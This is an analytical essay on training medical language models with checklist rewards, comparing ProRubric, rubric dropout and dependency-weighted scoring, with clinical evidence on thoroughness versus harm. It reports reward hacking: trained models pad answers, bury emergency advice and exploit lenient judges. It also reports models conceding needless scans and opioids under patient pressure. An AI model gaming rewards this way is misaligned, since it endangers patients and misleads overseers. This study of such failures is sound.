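One of the test questions reads, in full, "My baby has a fever." Two of the physicians' criteria apply to it. The first requires the answer to recommend care with enough urgency, without being alarmist or burying the referral in text. The second requires the answer either to ask for the details that determine whether the baby needs emergency care or to explain what to do in each likely situation. The trained model's answer met neither criterion and was 10,890 characters long, which would take a parent about seven minutes to read.

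The fall in appropriateness is fairly certain, but the figure of 28 points is not, because the size of the fall depends on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro measured the 28-point drop, while a judge from the same family as the training judge measured a drop of 8. A third judge, GPT-5.6-luna, gave the untrained model only 33.7 and the trained one 14.4. On a set of answers that physicians had also judged, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with the physicians almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.62 compared with 0.65, where 1 is perfect). It did worse on questions that called for a complex response, at 0.45 compared with 0.57 among physicians.

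### What the reward favours before any training

If additive scoring draws a model towards the easiest points, the reward should favour those points before any training. To test this, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions and recorded how the reward changed.

Naming an item from the checklist without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Recommending a needless high-risk test hardly changed it (+0.3), and deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. If these effects add up, a model could drop its key advice, name one more item and gain about 6 points. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning raised the reward by 1.1, so differences of about a point are probably noise. The 0.9-point drop may understate the effect of removing the advice completely, since an answer might repeat it elsewhere.

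Another edit complicates the explanation. Adding correct, relevant material that no criterion required raised the reward by 22.7 points, three times as much as naming an item. A strict judge should have given no credit for it. Either the new material met some criteria after all, or the judge gave unearned credit, which would be a fault in the judging rather than the sum.

### Requiring criteria to hold together

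The researchers' own method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria for each question into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out an emergency, choosing tests and deciding what to do next. An answer gets a group's points only if it satisfies every criterion in the group:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{j \in G_k} q_j}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $G_k$ is a group of criteria, and $q_j$ is 1 if the answer does what criterion $j$ requires, or avoids the mistake it describes, and 0 otherwise. $W_k$ is the group's total points, counting penalties as positive. As with the cap, one missed criterion makes the product 0, but the answer loses only that group's points.

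Grouping criteria makes meeting one in isolation worth much less. Suppose a group has three criteria and the model meets each of the first two 20% of the time, independently. Meeting the third would then complete the group only 4% of the time, earning an average of 4% of the group's points. If the model met each of the first two 90% of the time, meeting the third would earn an average of 81%. The reward therefore encourages the model to complete groups it already nearly meets.

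But grouping alone can't correct the order of the two chest-pain answers. The short answer meets only the emergency criterion, so it scores nothing unless that criterion is in its own group. In that case, the short answer gets 10 points, but the long answer can still get 15 by meeting all the others. At best, grouping can produce a tie, by putting all five criteria together so that both answers get zero.

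ProRubric also gives each group a failure clause, a sentence describing what makes an answer fail that group regardless of its other content. If the physician put the four minor criteria in a second group that fails whenever the answer delays urgent care, the long answer would drop to 0 and the short one would keep its 0.40. As with a penalty or a cap, whoever writes the clause has to foresee the failure, and in ProRubric the writer is a language model.

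The researchers print one checklist before and after this treatment. A person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident asks what the cause could be. The original list has 32 criteria worth 233 points, which ProRubric turns into four groups:

| Group | Points | An answer fails if, for example, it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the emergency | 59 | doesn't recommend urgent evaluation or say not to eat or drink |
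| Possible causes | 118 | gives only harmless explanations or states a definite diagnosis |
| Expected tests | 36 | leaves out scans of both areas |
| Clear communication | 20 | uses unexplained jargon |

An answer that tells the patient to go straight to hospital but doesn't mention food and drink loses all 59 points for recognizing the emergency. Criteria within a group can no longer compensate for each other, but whole groups can, so an answer that never tells the patient to go to hospital could still earn the other 174 points, or 75% of the total.

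In the test with edited answers, grouping the original criteria without rewording them removed the reward for naming an item (−0.3). With ProRubric, naming an item still raised the reward by 2.2 points, but adding a needless test lowered it by 5.8.

### Changing one part at a time

The researchers then trained the 4B model with different versions of the reward. The table shows the main results, including two runs with a penalty that keeps the model close to how it behaved before this training.

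| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Sum of points | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
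| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Sum, with strong drift penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| ProRubric, with moderate drift penalty | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |

The new weights tripled the points for critical criteria, removed points for formatting and duplicates, and deducted points for needless tests, but they made no difference to appropriateness. This is evidence against the idea that better point values would fix checklists, and it fits Dawes's work on weights.

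Additive training lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points, and putting the same criteria into groups recovered 8.9 of them. The wording of the criteria didn't change, so this is good evidence that adding up the criteria causes some of the loss, but about two-thirds of the loss remains unexplained. ProRubric's rewording and failure clauses added only another 1.9 points, less than the difference between training runs (ProRubric's ranged from 34.5 to 39.8).

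Putting everything into a single group worked equally well for appropriateness (36.9), but coverage fell to 33.5. In that version, all the answers in about two-thirds of the sets received the same score, so the model had less to learn from.

The researchers conclude that length is not the cause, because answers 42% shorter were no more appropriate. But those answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the experiment only rules out a benefit from cutting very long answers to fairly long ones. The reinforcement learning runs that came closest to the untrained model's appropriateness all produced answers of under 5,000 characters. This doesn't show that brevity helped, because the drift penalty restrained everything else about those models too.

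They also say that the drift penalty works only by stopping the model from learning, which is roughly true of the strong penalty. But with the moderate penalty, ProRubric kept almost half of its gain in coverage and lost 6 points of appropriateness instead of 17. That looks like a better trade-off than any reward gave without a penalty.

No version trained by reinforcement learning got back to 54.1. When judges compared answers without a checklist, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric's model over the untrained one in about two-thirds of the pairs where it had a clear preference, but GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model in 80% of them.

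### One score, and one more criterion

The reward that gave one score for the whole list is the hybrid Gunjal and colleagues had tried. It did as well as ProRubric on the 4B model and slightly better on the 8B model, where appropriateness was 47.6, compared with 45.8 for ProRubric and 29.5 for the sum. It needs no groups, failure clauses or rewriting. Advocates of global judgment can reasonably claim this result as support, although the judge was a language model using a checklist and they want an experienced doctor to judge.

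People who want to redesign checklists can claim the other half of the experiment. Appropriateness is itself a checklist score. A few criteria that physicians chose for their importance detected damage that the longer lists had missed, so good judgment about an answer can't be entirely beyond the reach of written criteria. (Nobody trained a model on those few criteria here, and they might become a worse measure if somebody did.)

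The researchers also added one criterion to every checklist. It requires the answer to respond to what the person asked, stay within scope and suit that person. With ordinary additive scoring, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping did. Appropriateness also rose from 36.8 to 43.1 when they added the criterion to ProRubric, and from 36.7 to 44.1 when they added it to the single overall score.

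They don't count this as part of their method because the new criterion asks for almost the same thing as the physicians' criteria. That is a fair reason not to emphasize the number, but the result still means that a missing criterion caused much of the damage, and that fixing the criteria and the sum together worked better than fixing either one. The new criterion also carried between a sixth and a third of the points, far more than a typical one.

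Results from other subjects also suggest that the sum alone is not to blame. The same kind of additive training raised appropriateness by 16 points in writing, measured with a different set of criteria, but lowered it by 11 points in science. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most about 3 of the lost points, while ProRubric, which also rewrites the criteria, recovered 7.5.

Some RubricHub criteria are bad. *Rubric Dropout* reproduces the checklist for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. A good answer needs a sentence or two. The checklist has 16 criteria, including requirements to use two synonyms for the condition at least twice each, to use the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and to include a section titled "Upper Age Limit". Another criterion rewards brevity. No way of combining the verdicts on these criteria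 would describe a helpful reply well.

Zhu and colleagues tested the criteria more cleanly by keeping the scoring the same and changing only the source of the list. Models trained on criteria from a single language model scored between 23.6 and 26.0 on the hard subset of HealthBench. The score rose to 32.7 when three language models wrote criteria independently and the researchers kept only those that all three had proposed. It rose again, to 36.4, when the researchers replaced the yes-or-no verdicts with their penalty for wrong statements.

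### The judge's share

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also rules out the judge as an explanation for the collapse. However, the researchers changed only the judge that graded the finished models. Doubao-mini supplied the reward in all the medical comparisons, so they did not test whether a better training judge would have prevented some of the damage. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, a stronger judge prevented more than half of the decline in overall quality.

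The judge seems to have mattered here too. After additive training, a judge from Doubao-mini's family passed the answer and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not in 44 to 46% of the verdicts on the physicians' criteria, up from 27.5% before training. The model may have been learning what that family of judges accepts, much as the model in the experiment by Wang and colleagues learned to praise itself when the reward favoured doing so.

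Fan and Yoon designed a reward to stop judges from giving points for missing content. The judge gives each criterion three scores, for whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there and whether evidence supports it. The criterion's final score is the lowest of the three. Models trained this way scored 2.5 to 3.2 points higher on the hard subset of HealthBench than models trained with ordinary checklist rewards.

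The method also lowers the reward for padding and revises unclear criteria during training, so its gains can't all be attributed to better judging. In practice, the judge's errors are hard to separate from flaws in the criteria. If the criterion is "considers the patient's location", a judge can defend giving the point to an answer that only mentions regional differences, but that verdict would clearly be a mistake if the criterion were "asks for the patient's location".

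### Learning from chosen answers

The best medical results in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers and receives no reward. The examples came from a set released with RubricHub, and each had the highest checklist score of six attempts. Training raised appropriateness from 54.1 to 66.3 for the 4B model and from 62.5 to 75.6 for the 8B model. The 4B model also matched ProRubric on HealthBench's full criteria (35.1 and 34.7).

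So a checklist did no obvious harm when it was used only to choose among six finished answers. But in reinforcement learning, the model has thousands of chances to learn what earns points, and its answers can move far from anything a sensible writer would produce. The example answers may also have come from a more capable model, which would give imitation an advantage unrelated to checklists.

Imitation lowered scores on other tests. The 4B model's score on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical examination, fell from 65.2 to 59.5. The 8B model lost 12 points on a difficult science test, while ProRubric and ordinary additive training each raised the score by about 7.

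### Counting unnecessary sentences

The reward that Ryu and colleagues used to shorten answers depends partly on precision, the share of an answer's sentences that are correct and necessary. To decide which sentences are necessary, a judge matches them to criteria. The sentences that address a criterion share one credit equally, and a sentence with too little credit counts as unnecessary. If four sentences address the same criterion by recommending the same medicine, each gets a quarter of the credit.

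The reward combines precision, $P$, with the share of checklist points earned, $R$:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is the $F_1$ score from *EXPERTLONGBENCH*, and a higher $\beta$ gives more weight to coverage. An answer that earns every checklist point, but in which only a quarter of the sentences are necessary and correct, scores 0.40. An answer that earns 80% of the points with 90% precision scores 0.85. A plain average of the two measures would have given the first answer 0.63. When Ryu and colleagues trained a model with a plain average, coverage fell from 32.5% to 26.2% while precision rose slightly.

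Ordinary checklist training had lowered precision from 46.6% to 25.5%, and the new reward raised it to 53.2%. On HealthBench, GPT-5.4 preferred the answers of the model trained with the new reward to the untrained model's 74.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% after ordinary training. Coverage there was almost unchanged, at 25.2% and 25.9%.

A simpler reward, based on a well-instructed judge's overall verdict, again did about as well as a more elaborate formula. The judge compared each new answer with one from the untrained model and gave 1 point if it preferred the new one overall. Its instructions mentioned coverage, necessity and correctness. GPT-5.4 preferred the resulting model's answers to the untrained model's 71.6% of the time on HealthBench, though they covered less (22.8%). With different instructions for GPT-5.4, this reward did slightly better than the precision method on HealthBench,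 at 89.4% compared with 88.6%.

The precision measure accounts for padding but not for which advice matters most, because it defines necessary content by the checklist. In the chest-pain example, lifestyle advice counts as necessary because a criterion covers it. If every sentence in both answers is correct and addresses some criterion, the short answer scores 0.57 and the long one, which never mentions an ambulance, scores 0.75.

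### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, a program removes a random share of a question's criteria at each training step and scores all the answers to that question on the rest. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns points only some of the time. With half the criteria removed, an 8B model averaged 30.1 on the hard subset of HealthBench late in training when scored by a stronger judge, compared with 28.2 without dropout. On a science test, dropout raised the score by 7 points. Removing 60% of the criteria made the medical result slightly worse than removing none.

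The best medical score during training was almost the same with dropout (31.5) as without it (31.2). Dropout mainly slows the later decline, so a developer who knew when to stop would gain very little from it. Most developers don't know when to stop, because checking progress with a better judge is expensive.

Checklists often contain overlapping criteria, which weakens the method. If three criteria cover the same thing and the program drops each with probability one half, it drops all three only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria as a block removes them all half the time, and this raised the 8B model's medical score by a further 0.8 points.

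Random removal is as likely to drop a vital criterion as a trivial one. The short chest-pain answer earns all its points for the instruction to call an ambulance, and that criterion would be missing half the time. The researchers mention that a developer could exempt vital criteria from removal, but they did not try it.

### Criteria that depend on other criteria

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, agree that the sum is at fault but object to hard rules for replacing it. They point out that some criteria make sense only if an answer has met others. An answer shouldn't get full credit for how it uses evidence, for example, if the evidence is wrong. Before training, a language model draws up a map of these dependencies for each checklist. The credit for criterion $i$ is then

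$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_j \left(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the judge's score for the criterion, from 0 to 1, and the product covers the criteria it depends on. The number $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of the credit that survives if criterion $j$ fails completely. Lv and colleagues set it at 0.6 for a weak dependency, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 where the criterion wouldn't apply at all.

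This rule can put the chest-pain answers in the right order. If all four minor criteria depend strongly on the emergency instruction, the long answer keeps a fifth of its 15 points and scores 0.12, while the short one still scores 0.40. The result relies on the language model correctly rating a discussion of risk factors as of little use to a man who hasn't called an ambulance.

Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with different versions of the reward and tested it on 500 HealthBench conversations. The plain sum scored 56.7 and their method 62.9. A strict version, which gave no credit for a criterion if one it depended on had failed, scored 54.6. A version with the dependencies between criteria shuffled at random scored 55.8, so the gain came from getting the dependencies right. In 250 blind comparisons, people preferred their method's answers to the plain sum's in 73% of those that weren't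 ties, but they were judging how well the answers fitted the checklist, not whether the medicine was correct.

The poor result for the strict version is a reason for caution about hard rules. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, and *CARE* (2026) does so if it breaks any criterion written to catch reward hacking. Like the cap, such rules magnify the judge's mistakes. ProRubric's groups are also strict, yet they helped. One difference is that a failed group does not affect the others, while a failed prerequisite can cancel a chain of criteria. The two studies also measured different things, since Lv and colleagues did not test their models on a separate measure of appropriateness.

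They also tested whether rewording the criteria would work as well as changing the sum. They wrote each dependency into the criterion itself, so that an answer earned credit only if it also met the earlier condition, and then added up the points as usual. Averaged over two models and tests of medicine, writing and law, the plain sum scored 66.5, the rewritten criteria 70.2 and the full method 73.3. Rewording the criteria therefore achieved more than half of the full method's improvement.

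## Whether thoroughness helps or harms patients

Whether developers should reward coverage or brevity depends on how much patients are harmed by omissions and how much by excess detail. Checklist scores can't settle this, because a checklist can give the same credit to content that changes what the reader should do, content that is true but makes no difference, and content that hides or delays the most important advice.

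The same sentence can help one reader and harm another. The table uses the earlier example of the man with chest pain, this time on the assumption that he is having a heart attack.

| Content | The man at home | The emergency doctor treating him | His family doctor a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call an ambulance now | Changes what he does | Makes no difference | Makes no difference |
| A torn aorta can cause similar pain | Delays his call | May prevent a dangerous treatment | Makes no difference |
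| Stopping smoking lowers the risk of another attack | Delays his call | Makes no difference yet | Changes the plan |

An emergency doctor needs to consider a torn aorta because the blood thinners used for heart attacks can kill a patient who has one. A man at home with chest pain can't act on that information, and reading it delays his call for help.

In the trained model's response described earlier, the advice to call 911 came after 2,165 characters. Reading that far takes more than a minute, but a greater danger is that the man stops reading before he reaches the advice. If a tenth of the remaining readers gave up every 500 characters, more than a third would never reach it.

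### The danger of leaving things out

The best evidence for thoroughness comes from NOHARM, a test of how much harm models' medical recommendations could do (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, *First, do NOHARM*, 2025). Its 100 cases, in 10 specialties, are based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. The test also includes 1,000 variants with changed details that should not affect the advice. For each case, Wu and colleagues listed good and bad actions a doctor might take, 4,249 in all.

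Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every action from 1 to 9. A 1 meant that taking the action could cause severe harm, and a 9 meant that omitting it could. An error counted as severe only if all three raters agreed. For clearly appropriate or inappropriate actions, the three ratings were within two points of each other 95.5% of the time.

The researchers tested 20 leading models and four specialized clinical tools. Each system made potentially severe errors in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, which was worse than any of the models. Ismail and colleagues also found that models missed most of the critical criteria in their scenarios.

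These results favour covering the important actions rather than every action. NOHARM's scoring reflects this by giving a severe error 24 times the weight of a mild one. Suppose that failing to send the man with chest pain to emergency care is severe and that omitting any of the four minor items is mild. The short answer then covers 24 of the 28 weighted points and the long one covers 4. NOHARM combines coverage with precision in an $F_1$ score. If neither answer recommends anything inappropriate, the short one scores 0.92 and the long one 0.25, which ranks them correctly.

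Good coverage didn't require long answers. General-purpose models did better when the prompt asked them to be complete, and one version of that prompt asked for only 200 words. The specialized tools did worse with such prompts.

The proportion of omissions may overstate how often the models overlooked something. The NOHARM researchers acknowledge that their automated grader was very strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might not expect a consultant to spell out. The raters also considered only medical harm to the patient, so a wasteful but harmless test barely lowered a model's score.

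The intended reader also matters. Doctors wrote these requests for a specialist's advice, and a doctor can ignore a recommendation that doesn't suit the patient. In a randomized study, 101 physicians scored higher on cases where they could consult GPT-5.4, and would have scored higher still if they had included everything it recommended. Inappropriate actions lower the score, so most of what the physicians left out must have been worth including, at least by the raters' standards. This is good evidence for giving doctors thorough treatment advice, but it can't show that a frightened patient would benefit from the same list.

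### Recommending too much

Models also recommend care that patients don't need. Si, Meng and colleagues, in *Quality safety and disparity of an AI chatbot in managing chronic diseases*, ran 384 consultations between simulated patients and the Chinese chatbot ERNIE Bot. It made the right diagnosis in 77.3% of them and prescribed correct drugs in 94.3%, but it also recommended unnecessary tests in 91.9% and unnecessary drugs in 57.8%. A checklist without penalties would not have lowered its score for either fault. Pursuit's *The promise and peril of AI chatbots in healthcare* reports that ChatGPT and DeepSeek were also far more likely than doctors to suggest unnecessary tests and drugs.

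Shorter answers might not fix this. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models and physicians three yes-or-no questions about each patient: whether to manage the problem at home, whether to see a clinician in person, and whether to order a test or referral. Even with yes-or-no answers, most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. This tendency grew when the researchers changed the patient's gender or made the description more emotional or hesitant.

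The five models differed widely. If about 85% of the patients needed a visit, as the published figures suggest, physicians correctly advised against a visit for about 90% of those who didn't need one, compared with about 94% for GPT-4o and only 39% for Llama 3.3. The comparison favors the physicians, because the right answer was whatever most of them chose. All five models are also now old.

Some needless care comes from giving patients what they ask for. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients pressed models for care they didn't need, and the models gave in to 44.0% of requests for CT scans and 27.2% of requests for opioids. The researchers suspect that the models give less weight to harms that are delayed or uncertain. A needless scan exposes the patient to radiation and may reveal a harmless abnormality that leads to further procedures.

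### Triage, diagnosis and treatment

In triage, the reader mainly needs to know how urgently to get help and where. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 cases, each in 16 versions. The tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. It also sent roughly 65% of non-urgent cases to a doctor, according to DHInsights (2026). (A tool for physicians had a more cautious profile in a similar test, which Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, describe.)

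In one of the emergencies, a patient had signs of early respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health described the danger in its explanation but advised the patient to wait. The response would have earned the point under a criterion that required only recognizing the danger, even though following the advice could have killed the patient.

A differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, leaves more room for thoroughness. An extra possibility takes a specialist a few seconds to consider and may turn out to be right. Testing for every possibility is more costly. Many laboratory tests define the normal range so that 5% of healthy people fall outside it. If a healthy person has 30 independent tests of this kind, the probability of at least one abnormal result is

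$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79$$

A plan with more than 30 tests, like the one Brodeur and colleagues' graders scored as helpful, could therefore easily lead to false alarms and still more tests.

A treatment plan requires more than one decision, and NOHARM shows that leaving out an important one can be dangerous. But the patient has to undergo or pay for whatever the plan includes, and each extra drug can have side effects or interact with the others.

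### False claims in longer answers

Extra content may also be false. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) measured the accuracy of biographies that a model wrote at different lengths. About 94.5% of claims were correct at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at around 500. When the model described other facts, accuracy fell only from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

These declines are small, but if the number of claims grows in proportion to length, a 500-word biography contains more than eight times as many false claims as a 100-word one. Neither task was medical, so the exact rates may not apply to health advice.

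*From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) found a similar problem when models rewrote doctors' messages to patients to make them more empathetic. Rewrites of messages under 200 characters contained on average 1.45 to 1.90 times as many facts as the originals, depending on the model. Rewrites of messages over 600 characters added hardly any.

The researchers think the models treat a brief message as incomplete and try to fill in what is missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this without losing accuracy. For the other models, precision was 12 to 23 percentage points lower on short messages than on long ones, because more of what they added was unsupported. A doctor may have kept the message short because the patient needed to know only one thing.

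Answers can also be too short. In *AdversaRiskQA* (2026), which tests whether models correct false statements in questions about health and other high-risk subjects, answers under 200 characters tended to be less accurate than those between 400 and 800. A short answer may not have room to explain the mistake, although the difficulty of the question also affects length. The average answer from Mahmoud and colleagues' trained model is far longer than 800 characters.

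### What people conclude from a chatbot's answers

An accurate answer helps only if the reader draws the right conclusion from it. Andrew Bean and colleagues tested this in a randomized study of about 1,300 people in the UK, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Doctors helped write ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to life-threatening bleeding in the brain (Reuters, 2026). Participants had to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital. Some used one of three chatbots, while a control group used any other source they liked.

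The models did well in standard tests without human users. But Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that people who used them identified a relevant condition in only about a third of cases and chose the right action in less than 44%. The control group did just as well. Much of the models' medical knowledge therefore didn't reach their users.

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes three problems the researchers found. People often didn't know what information to give the chatbot. Small differences in how they phrased a question could produce very different answers. The replies often mixed good and bad recommendations, which people struggled to tell apart.

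The study is evidence about interaction. It doesn't show that shorter answers would have helped, because the researchers randomly assigned people to use a chatbot or not but didn't randomize the length of its replies. People had difficulty telling good recommendations from bad ones. This fits the worry about padding, since each extra recommendation is another one to judge, though even a two-sentence reply can mix good and bad recommendations.

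The result raises a problem for grading only the finished reply, whether with a checklist or an overall rating. A reply may contain all the right content and still leave the user with the wrong plan. It may also be wrong because the user left out a symptom the model should have asked about.

A little direct evidence suggests that people find the amount of information a burden. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), 7 of 15 people using chatbots for health questions said they sometimes got more information than they expected, for example treatments and health warnings in an answer about the causes of a symptom. Five of the 15 checked answers against familiar medical websites, which presumably takes longer when an answer contains more claims. The study is too small to show whether the extra information led to worse decisions.

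### Evidence from clinics

Evidence from real patients could show whether fewer omissions are worth some extra tests. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) measured omissions and extra tests at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, then revised it after reading a language model's feedback. A physician examined and treated the same patient, and later judged both plans without being told which one the model had influenced. The table shows some of the physicians' judgments.

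| Problem | Plans before feedback | Change after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Missing diagnosis | 42.6% | None |
| Missing medication | 38.3% | −2.5 points |
| Missing care instructions | 41.1% | −2.2 points |
| Incorrect or unnecessary medication | 20.8% | +0.4 points (not significant) |
| Tests unlikely to be useful | 8.0 per 100 patients | +2.2 per 100 patients |
| Any error | 64.2% | −0.9 points (not significant) |

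The feedback slightly reduced omissions and slightly increased useless testing. The physicians saw no clear overall reduction in harm, although there was weak evidence that the feedback prevented a few of the worst plans. The health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative but more urinary infection and anaemia tests that did, and they missed about as many cases as before. The researchers had designed the prompt to keep the feedback concise and avoid excessive testing, so a less careful prompt might have led to more useless tests.

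Doctors who worked only from written records saw a larger improvement than those who had met the patients. Academic physicians reviewed the plans for 59 of the patients, whom the researchers had selected because the treating physicians saw a large potential harm or a large change between the two plans. The share of plans in which the academics found errors fell by 15.8 percentage points after the feedback. When the physicians who had met these patients judged the plans, the drop was only 3.6 points and was not statistically significant.

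Abaluck and colleagues traced the disagreement mainly to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics may have understood the long-term risks better, or the treating physicians may have known better what their patients would do. The academics were judging errors and harm, not counting checklist items. Even if an expert's judgment of the text replaces a checklist, the answer rated best may therefore not be the one that helps the patient most.

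*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of 39,849 visits to Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, found a similar gap between records and outcomes. Physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had help from a language model. When GPT-4.1 was used to review visits from the same study, the reductions were 19% and 22%.

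A later trial there followed patients as well as reviewing their records. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers (trained practitioners who are not physicians) to work with or without the model. Reviewers again preferred the records from the group with the model. The odds that they rated a treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high, and the odds that they rated a note comprehensive were 1.68 times as high.

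Patients whose clinicians had the model did not clearly do better. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of them and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were lower with the model (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% interval, 0.55 to 1.08, included no effect. Agweyu and colleagues consider a large benefit unlikely but can't rule out a small one. They also found that spending on antibiotics was slightly lower with the model, even though the notes were more comprehensive.

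All three studies compared care with a model to care without one. None compared a model trained or selected with checklists to one trained or selected by experts' overall judgments, and apparently no other trial has either. We therefore can't determine from these studies which scoring method is better, though they show that higher ratings for plans don't prove that patients benefit.

A trial that compared scoring methods by patients' outcomes would have to be large. Reliably detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 10,800 patients in each group, more than twice as many as in the Kenyan trial. Allowing for similarities between patients who share a clinician would raise that number. The difference between two scoring methods might also be smaller than half a percentage point.

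A study of what people decide to do would be much easier. Researchers could give two groups the same key advice, adding extra material for only one group, and ask what they would do next. If 44% chose the right action after reading the longer version, about 1,100 decisions in each group would suffice to detect a rise to 50% with the shorter one. A study the size of Bean's could collect that many. The same design could compare answers from models trained with different rewards, with patients as participants in one version and specialists in another.
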